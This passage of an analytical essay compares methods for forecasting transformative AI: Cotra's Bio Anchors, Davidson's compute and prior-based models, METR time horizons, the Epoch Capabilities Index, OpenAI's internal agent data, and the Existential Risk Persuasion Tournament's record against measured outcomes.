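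Together, the long-run rates imply that effective compute grows by a factor of about

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5

a year. For each year, the model works out how much effective compute the best-funded project could afford, then adds up the probability that this is enough. Suppose a project can afford 3 × 10³⁴ operations. That exceeds the medians for the lifetime, short-horizon and genome estimates, which have a combined weight of 30%, and equals the median for the medium horizon, which adds half of its 30%. The total is 45%. This is only a rough calculation because each estimate is really a wide distribution, but it comes close to the 47% that Cotra's model gives for 2050.

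The full model gives transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 78% chance before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstated the chance of an early arrival because it left out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought it understated the chance of a later one, since researchers would have had time to find other routes to transformative AI.

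### AI that speeds up AI research

In Bio Anchors, AI doesn't help to build its successors. Tom Davidson added this effect in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which describes AI progress in terms of a distance and a speed. The distance runs from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do essentially all of them, which is Davidson's definition of AGI. His best guess was that AGI requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI at the 20% level. He estimated the speed by simulating an economy in which companies spend money on chips and on research into better chips and algorithms.

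In Davidson's model, AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms as it becomes able to do more tasks. The additional research improves both, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more. Davidson also expected investors to spend far more once they saw what AI could do.

In Davidson's model, doubling the total research effort so far yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers, so if AI does all the research on algorithms, each round of improvement makes a slightly larger one possible. Progress therefore accelerates sharply toward the end, and much more of it happens in the years just before full automation than in the years just after 2023.

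Accounting for AI speeding up its own development moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). (Alexander's dates for Bio Anchors differ from Epoch AI's by a year.) Later models, including the AI Futures Model, also account for this effect. But Alexander wrote in February 2026 that it had barely begun, so it can't explain why progress had already been faster than both forecasts predicted.

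### Comparing the inputs with measurements

In 2025 John Crox compared the models' growth rates with data from Epoch AI. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation, which required foreseeing much of the boom in data centres. They had ignored the growing length of training runs. Their large error was to underestimate algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was about 200%. Over ten years, improvement of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 14, and improvement of 200% a year multiplies it by 59,000.

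Effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, according to Epoch AI's figures. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6, but that number is doubtful because he also gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical compute alone. Cotra's long-run rates multiply to about 2.5, and Crox also gives a growth rate of about 2.5 for Davidson's original model. Alexander may have mixed up two columns or included the rapid rise that Cotra expected before 2025.

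A simplified example shows how much the growth rate matters. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, with about 10²³ operations. The halfway point of Cotra's weighted distribution is near 10³⁵, which is 12 orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, closing the gap takes 12/log₁₀(*g*) years.

| Assumed growth in effective compute | Factor per year | Years to close the gap |
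|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| The same, with the algorithmic rate from her main source | 3.1 | 24.4 |
| Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Cotra's rates, with Epoch AI's algorithmic rate | 5.6 | 16.0 |
| Epoch AI's rates throughout | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Correcting only the algorithmic rate removes about 14 of the 18.5 years between the top and bottom rows, so that rate accounts for most of the error.

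Growth isn't constant in the full models. In Cotra's, spending and prices eventually reach limits, while in Davidson's, growth speeds up as AI takes over research. Today's pace can't continue indefinitely either. Crox estimated that after about 2030 it would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training alone. The full models also treat the compute requirement as a distribution rather than a single number. If effective compute grew 2.5 times a year, it would pass the lifetime estimate around 2033 and the evolution estimate around 2065. At 10.7 times a year, it would pass them around 2025 and 2037. Faster growth makes the choice of biological estimate matter less. It also suggests that the lifetime estimate was too low, since effective compute has probably passed 10²⁸ without any change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

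### How the algorithmic estimate went wrong

Cotra had written that, of her model's four main parts, she had "spent the least time thinking about" algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify images. By 2019, the best program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a program from 2012, to classify images equally well. The computation required had halved about every 16 months.

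Cotra slowed this to every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on reducing the computing power needed to reach a well-defined image benchmark, but couldn't do the same for transformative AI because nobody has built it. The argument was sensible, though Cotra said some readers might want to adjust the rate the other way. In the simplified example, her adjustment adds about six years.

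*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* offers an explanation for the rest of the error. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and developers had already made most of the simple improvements, while those working at the frontier still had plenty left to find.

The newer estimates agree surprisingly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three for language models, which imply that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. But one of the three is a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. If the rate varies so much between tasks, the rate for today's language models also may not apply to whatever AGI turns out to need. The case for a much faster rate than Cotra's is strong, but entering exactly 3.0 for the next decade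 still requires judgment.

### What the rerun changed

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers. By his own account, Crox also cut the model's requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He did so because he judged that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, getting from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, so if AI had already reached 2.5%, AGI had to be closer than Davidson thought.

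| Change to Davidson's central settings | AI can do all economic tasks |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for AGI | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then allowed growth to slow as costs rose and produced three scenarios, with dates between 2026 and 2035 and an average of about 2030. (The 2026 scenario is about to fail.)

The measured growth rates therefore moved the date by five or six years. The rest of the change depends on the 2.5%. Crox based that figure on tests of AI agents and interviews with researchers, but nobody had measured it directly. He called the change to the growth rates uncontroversial and the 2.5% debatable. The forecast based only on the measurements is 2034.

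### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues with an imaginary version of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec had estimated from his study of the retina that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and projected when a supercomputer would match it. One did in 2008, so his hardware forecast was accurate, but no human-level AI followed.

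Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first, and not knowing either of the others is enough to make the predicted date unreliable. Cotra's model improves on Moravec's by including algorithmic progress and spreading its estimate of the computing power required over many orders of magnitude. But the true requirement may not be near the middle of that range, and nothing since 2020 has shown where it is.

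Yudkowsky also thought that Cotra's dates were too late. He reasoned that if the methods of 2020 would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Alexander gives him credit for expecting AI sooner than 2050, though so far the reason for the faster progress seems to be that existing methods improved quickly. Yudkowsky's forecast is hard to score because, as Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) notes, he offered few numbers beyond a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

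Yudkowsky's essay also invokes "Platt's Law", the joke that forecasters always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 fits it. Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that comparing the model with earlier forecasts does little to undermine it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms but values the model for setting limits on plausible dates. This use is more defensible, because a model can show that the computation of a brain, or even of evolution, may become affordable this century without showing in which decade human-level AI will arrive.

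Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's Law, the long decline in the cost of computing, would continue. If computing becomes cheap enough, any requirement will eventually be affordable. He added briefly that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. His main objection has mattered little so far, but the algorithmic forecast was the input that proved wrong.

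Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, although he had two more years of data. He also explained that the model gave early dates so little probability because Cotra treated the rates for prices and algorithms as fixed numbers, which left uncertainty about them out of the final distribution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) makes the same criticism and concludes that a corrected distribution would be much wider.

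In the simplified example, suppose a forecaster in 2020 thought Cotra's algorithmic rate and a threefold annual improvement equally likely. The gap would close in either 30 years or 16, around 2050 or 2036. Cotra tested how her results changed with different inputs and gave readers a version they could adjust. But the published probabilities came from her best guesses, and most people read only those.

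### Was it only one bad input?

Alexander concludes that Cotra got the structure right and one important number wrong. Much of the evidence supports this. AI improved mainly because developers used more computation and used it better, and the spending that Cotra expected took place. A commenter on her original announcement compared the framework to a climate model, which people can keep using while they correct its settings. The commenter wanted a lower requirement for transformative AI and could get an earlier date without building a new model.

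A critic who replied to Alexander in February 2026 argued that the worms were a warning, because the number of calculations that nematodes performed has no bearing on what engineers need to build AGI. Alexander's defence is that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out. He is right about the arithmetic. Dropping both the lifetime and evolution estimates from Cotra's table moves the middle of the distribution by about a quarter of an order of magnitude, or less than a year of growth at her rates. But the critic was objecting to the method. If it can produce an irrelevant estimate and give it a 10% weight, its more sensible-looking estimates may be no better founded.

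The critic also argued that reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, were the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Some of the progress since 2024 therefore came from a source that Cotra's model leaves out. Alexander thinks the change is too small to matter across 12 orders of magnitude, and longer reasoning uses extra compute every time, but a model that measures only training compute will still misjudge progress from other sources.

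One reader of Alexander's essay questioned whether the inputs determined the answer, suggesting that if Cotra had found faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. She could have done this without being dishonest, since people tend to check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom because there was really only one study to use.

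Cotra used her judgment to slow the study's rate, and she chose the weights. In 2022 she moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. Epoch AI lists among her reasons a lower bar for what counts as transformative and more confidence in scaling up existing methods. Cotra said these updates came largely from thinking and talking to people rather than from events. So a reasonable version of the model could have given a date ten years earlier without any new data on algorithms.

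There is also evidence against the suspicion. In the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a participant with some inside knowledge of the foundation estimates that its general view around 2020 was a median of about 30 years. The participant recalls that only Bio Anchors matched this, while one of Davidson's two reports gave a much later date and the other a much earlier one. The foundation probably would not have published all three if it had insisted on one respectable answer.

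Nobody can establish what influenced Cotra's choices, perhaps not even Cotra, but they were large enough to produce 2040 as easily as 2050. The same doubt applies to the rerun. Alexander notes approvingly that 2030 "matches the current vibes", but a builder who can lower a model's requirement by almost four orders of magnitude should be able to match most prevailing views. Current opinion also varies, and the LEAP experts' median was still 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. If they are right, Cotra's date will look very accurate even though her growth rates were wrong.

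### A forecast from failures alone

Before his 2023 model, Davidson forecast AGI using almost no information about AI. His "semi-informative priors" (2021) start from the number of years people have spent trying to build AGI. According to Epoch AI, the only other inputs are a reasonable starting guess, the growth of research effort and computing power, and the fact that nobody has succeeded.

The method extends Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. Let *p* be the chance of success in the first year of research and *n* the number of years that have ended in failure. The chance of success in the next year is

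1/(*n* + 1/*p*).

At the start, *n* is zero and the chance is *p*. Each failure then lowers the chance a little, because failure suggests that the problem is hard. Laplace's original rule amounts to setting *p* at 1/2, which would have given the researchers of 1956 an even chance of building AGI within a year, a more optimistic forecast than even Herbert Simon's.

Suppose instead that *p* is 1/300. The field of AI dates from 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, and the chance for the next year was 1/(64 + 300), or about 0.27%. To find the chance over 16 years, multiply together the chances of failing in each one:

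363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379.

Almost everything cancels, which leaves a 95.8% chance of failure and a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting guess. With *p* at 1/100, the chance over the same 16 years is 9%, and with *p* at 1/1000 it is 1.5%. The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If forecasters count research effort instead of years, and the next 16 years contain as much of it as the previous 64, the chance rises from 4% to 15%. Davidson combined several such versions. According to Epoch AI, the result was a 6% chance of AGI by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, which puts the median after 2100.

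Around 2022, Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, and gave Davidson's priors 28%, second only to Bio Anchors at 50%. Davidson's method doesn't require an estimate of how much computation AGI takes, which Cotra, Davidson and Crox all had to guess for other models. It is also hard to bias toward an early date, because an exciting year counts the same as a dull one.

For the same reason, progress short of AGI can't change its estimate. In the example, the chance of AGI in the following year fell from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370 between 2020 and 2026, and it would have fallen by the same amount if AI research had stopped producing results in 2020.

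## Extrapolating measured trends

Trend extrapolation relies almost entirely on what AI can already do, which Davidson's semi-informative priors leave out. METR's time-horizon chart is the best-known example. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and the group's later AI Futures Model builds on it. The chart also gave definite expectations for 2026, so people can already test it, which they can't do with most timeline methods.

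### From timed tasks to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The idea was that AI agents (models with tools that let them act over many steps) fail at long tasks more often because they can't string the steps together than because they lack the skill for any one step. If so, the time a task takes a person should be a good guide to how hard it is for an agent. METR (2025) reported in its post announcing the work, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that this time strongly predicted whether agents succeeded.

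METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR has well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

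An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, β is how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length, and σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is therefore 50%. For an 80% chance, the expression inside σ has to be about 1.39.

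Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. The curve gives it an 86% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 35% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 48 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. METR estimates horizons this way for each model, plots them on a logarithmic scale against release dates and draws a straight line through them. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

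People often misread time horizons. The hours measure how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once.

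METR's professionals also start each task without prior context. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than someone who already knows the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore covers less than a day's work by an experienced employee.

### Three doubling times and one year of results

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it released version 1.1, which had more long tasks, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the doubling time for recent models was now about four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that it was 3.6 months after Kinniment and colleagues' update in November 2026.

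These rates soon lead to very different forecasts. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which had a horizon of about five hours.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Projection for October 2026 | Projection for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 15 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 34 hours | 48 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 42 hours | 61 hours |

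Only the first two rows are real forecasts, because METR estimated the 3.6-month rate when it already had results from 2026.

Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was an early test of the three rates, which by then implied horizons of 6.4 to 8.1 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate was above all three projections, but the interval contained them all, so the result couldn't show which rate was right.

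In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. All three projections for December are above 16 hours, so METR could not use the tasks behind the four-month trend to check that trend's projection. The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer.

According to Faisal, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about a working week on the new tasks. GPT-6 Astra was available by October. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled three times in at most eleven months, or about once every 3.7 months. The four-month trend predicted 34 hours for October, which is fairly close, but the seven-month trend predicted 15 hours, too low by a factor of 2.7.

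Measurement error probably doesn't explain that gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. For example, METR ignores failed human attempts, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size could reduce 40 hours to 17, which is close to the slow trend, but it would presumably also shrink the five hours for Opus 4.5, leaving the growth between them unchanged. That is why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, although the horizons changed a lot.

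An error that grows or shrinks with task length would not cancel out. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If so, their times would be too short for a typical expert, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR estimates.

Changing the tasks could bias the trend the other way. Suppose each doubling on the earlier tasks shows up as 1.2 doublings on the November ones. Three measured doublings would then equal 2.5 on the earlier scale, or one every 4.4 months. That is slower than METR's latest figure, but still much faster than one every seven months.

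### Where to start the line

In early 2026 a forecaster could have defended either of the first two rates. The seven-month rate used more data, going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The four-month rate used fewer models, but they were built more like the ones the forecaster was trying to predict. How far back to look depends on whether the forecaster thinks AI development changed in 2024, so the forecaster can't decide it from the data alone.

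In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had already found that the doubling time depended on the period measured. It was around 210 days over the whole history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first eight months of 2025. Starting from five hours in November 2025, these imply 18, 22 and 38 hours by December 2026. The estimate from the shortest period came closest, but it was based on the fewest models and so was the most likely to be skewed by chance.

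A forecaster who prefers the recent rate needs a reason to think it will last. The usual explanation for the speed-up is reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt problems and reward the answers that pass a check. Around 2024 they began to use much more computing power for it. Multiplying a small amount by ten is easy, but growth at that pace has to stop once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's computing power. If this explanation is right, the doubling time should drift back towards seven months. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up AI research would instead predict that the doubling time will keep shrinking.

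Part of the apparent speed-up may also come from using human time as the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 turned out to be almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's did, according to the proper scoring rules described earlier.

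Leading models crossed the easy stretch in about 2023 and 2024, so some of the improvement in those years required a smaller gain in ability than it seemed to. The easy stretch doesn't explain the fast growth of 2026. Fithian found that for tasks longer than 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, as METR assumes.

METR defends its exponential trend by arguing that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It did not fit an S-curve because it saw no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

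The choice of window matters more the further ahead a forecast extends. Going from a time horizon of a working week to one of a working year (2,000 hours) takes 5.6 doublings. Starting from October 2026, that would take until mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and until early 2030 if it doubles every seven. Treating either date as a forecast of AGI would also require an argument that a one-year horizon on software tasks is enough for AGI.

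### What the tasks leave out

According to METR (2026), most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds more than half the time at almost every task length tested. To estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%, METR has to extend the fitted curve past most of its data, using a few long tasks whose human completion times are often guesses. A couple of extra failures can move the estimate by hours, which explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide.

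METR can write longer tasks, though timing people on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive. Its reliance on tasks with answers a program can check is harder to fix. In follow-up work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole result than when an automatic test did. Someone who asks for software usually wants it to be readable and easy to change as well as correct.

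The November update therefore included tasks that call for judgment, as described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures show that a week-long horizon in programming doesn't carry over to research as a whole. They are weaker evidence about the trend, because when every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't show whether the latest one came close. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels, so work that needs judgment might be several years behind programming on a similar path. Or it might improve much more slowly, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or takes months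 to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Deciding between these possibilities would take results from several rounds of the same judgment tasks, and METR has published only one round.

### A second trend line

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* depends less on any one set of tasks. Its points don't correspond to hours or dollars, and Lewis argued that the distances between models partly reflect the choice of curve. But Epoch AI has used the scale long enough to compare the index with its earlier values. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

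Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the index in October, with 169 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November described the new score as above the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score within days. The index therefore ended 2026 a little above its earlier trend.

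It is hard to be more precise than "a little," because existing scores get revised. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, their scores were 169 and 166. Astra's three-point change equals about two and a half months of progress at the earlier rate, so a revision can be more than half as large as the jump that set the record.

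The index and the time horizon both rose quickly in 2026, but they are not fully independent evidence, because both consist largely of tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other abilities might not have sped up as much. A fourth measure, on which models worked without tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

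Epoch AI also gave six of the models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, including designing graphics and writing short research reports, with roughly the background a new hire would get. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. None of the six reliably met Epoch AI's standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with the two new leaders of the index, and neither met the standard.

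### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

AI companies have better data on this question because their researchers hand real work to agents all day. OpenAI published some of this data in November 2026. When its staff delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March.

The average hides large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at one company succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Time horizons also don't measure cost, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

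A 46% success rate saves a lot of work when a person is there to catch the failures, but it is much less useful for a project that runs by itself. If a project has four steps in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, all four succeed only 4% of the time. OpenAI similarly wrote in September that a failure anywhere in the research process can hold up the rest.

The rate of improvement is easier to reconcile with METR's trend. If success falls with task length as in the earlier example (β = 0.6), going from 23% to 46% is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of the time horizon in roughly seven months, or one doubling every four months.

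This calculation assumes that the delegated tasks stayed equally hard, which they probably didn't. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes researchers giving agents more complex and longer-running work during 2026. If tasks within the two-to-four-hour group got harder, the calculation would understate the agents' improvement. But researchers also learn which tasks agents are good at and delegate more of those, which would lead it to overstate the improvement.

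### Naam's critique

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argues that company data like this contradicts the famous trend lines. Naam uses estimates that convert Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR time horizons, which put the leading model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one in Google's, so the real horizons would be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

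The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares each company's data with the estimate for the same model rather than for the leading model at the time. The original AI 2027 scenario does worse, with ratios of 111 and 114.

They also depend on the 80% threshold. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon is probably a little over two hours. METR puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours, which is 17 times as long. That gap is still huge, but much smaller than the factor of 133 at the 80% threshold.

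Naam's critics reply, among other things, that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible, for example because an instruction is wrong or a file is missing. Impossible tasks lower an agent's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible, and β is again 0.6 for the rest. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which cuts its 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Its 50% horizon falls by only a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80%.

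Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the tasks are impossible, but a modest number could shrink Naam's 33 to about 7, so the reply is serious. It is a less complete defence of the trend lines, because real work will still include bad instructions and missing files, which a good employee notices and asks about.

The choice of index, which is another objection to the conversion into a software time horizon, is too small a factor to explain the 33-fold gap. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored two points lower on software engineering alone than overall, and Fable 5.1 scored three points higher. At 14 points a year, three points is less than three months of progress, or under one doubling, whereas a 33-fold gap is five doublings.

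The choice of tasks is probably more important. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a researcher's two-hour task may depend on months of experience with the project. METR's freelancers would need much longer than two hours for such a task, so two hours at OpenAI may correspond to a full day or more on METR's scale. Naam would accept much of this, because he objects to forecasters reading benchmark hours as working hours, which METR itself has warned against.

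Some critics suggest that Anthropic, which has released less internal data, is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Even at METR's fastest doubling time, a lead of about 18 months would be needed to explain a 33-fold gap. A lead that long is hard to believe because the two companies' best public models were level on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October and November.

Some of the gap therefore seems real, but if it stays constant, it delays timeline forecasts less than the ratios suggest. If time horizons on real work are a tenth of those on METR's tasks, the delay is about a year at a 3.6-month doubling time and about two years at a seven-month doubling time.

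But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend lines predicted. If this continues, agents could become able to do a month of real research many years later than the chart implies. However, even the fast trend predicts barely more than one doubling in four months, and impossible tasks slow the growth of the 80% horizon as well as lowering its level. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish alone is a better measure of progress. With the same β of 0.6, it should rise from 46% to about 76% by June 2027 if horizons double every 3.6 months, and to about 63% if they double every seven months.

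## Human forecasts and simple extrapolation on the same questions

To find out whether trend lines predict AI better than people do, researchers have to compare forecasts from both on the same questions, made before anyone knows the outcomes. They have done something like this only a few times. The largest contest covered nuclear weapons and the climate as well as AI, and the smaller ones had about a dozen questions or fewer.

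### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity. According to the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. They finished about a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of their questions had known outcomes.

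Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
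| Its score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts for the three benchmarks averaged 30%, and the superforecasters' averaged 12%. If these figures are the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, unbiased forecasters would average about 50% over many such questions, because half the results would be above their median. On the olympiad, the experts were about as doubtful as Paul Christiano, who had put the chance of gold by 2025 at no more than 8%, and the superforecasters were far more doubtful.

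The experts typically gave the actual outcomes 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, a lead of about 1.5 bits per question on a logarithmic score. This gap is large, but the questions were not independent, because the same few language models accounted for the scores on all three benchmarks.

The results on climate technology are a further reason for caution. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. Their lead on the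 AI questions could reflect superior knowledge of AI, but it could also reflect enthusiasm for their own subject.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups tied. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

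### What the mixture hides

Individual forecasters did not beat either a no-change forecast or a trend extrapolation, but taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend extrapolation.

The result covers topics from bioweapons to solar power, and many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that hardly moved. A rule that always predicts no change is hard to beat on such questions, as Finley's tornado forecasts showed. The result therefore doesn't show that simple extrapolation predicts AI better than 169 carefully chosen people.

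On the AI benchmarks, the no-change rule would have done worse than the human forecasters, who expected scores to rise but underestimated by how much. An average over all 38 questions therefore combines some where caution helped with others where it was the main mistake. The institute's summary compares people with the baselines only across the full set, so it doesn't show whether trend extrapolation was more accurate than people on the AI questions.

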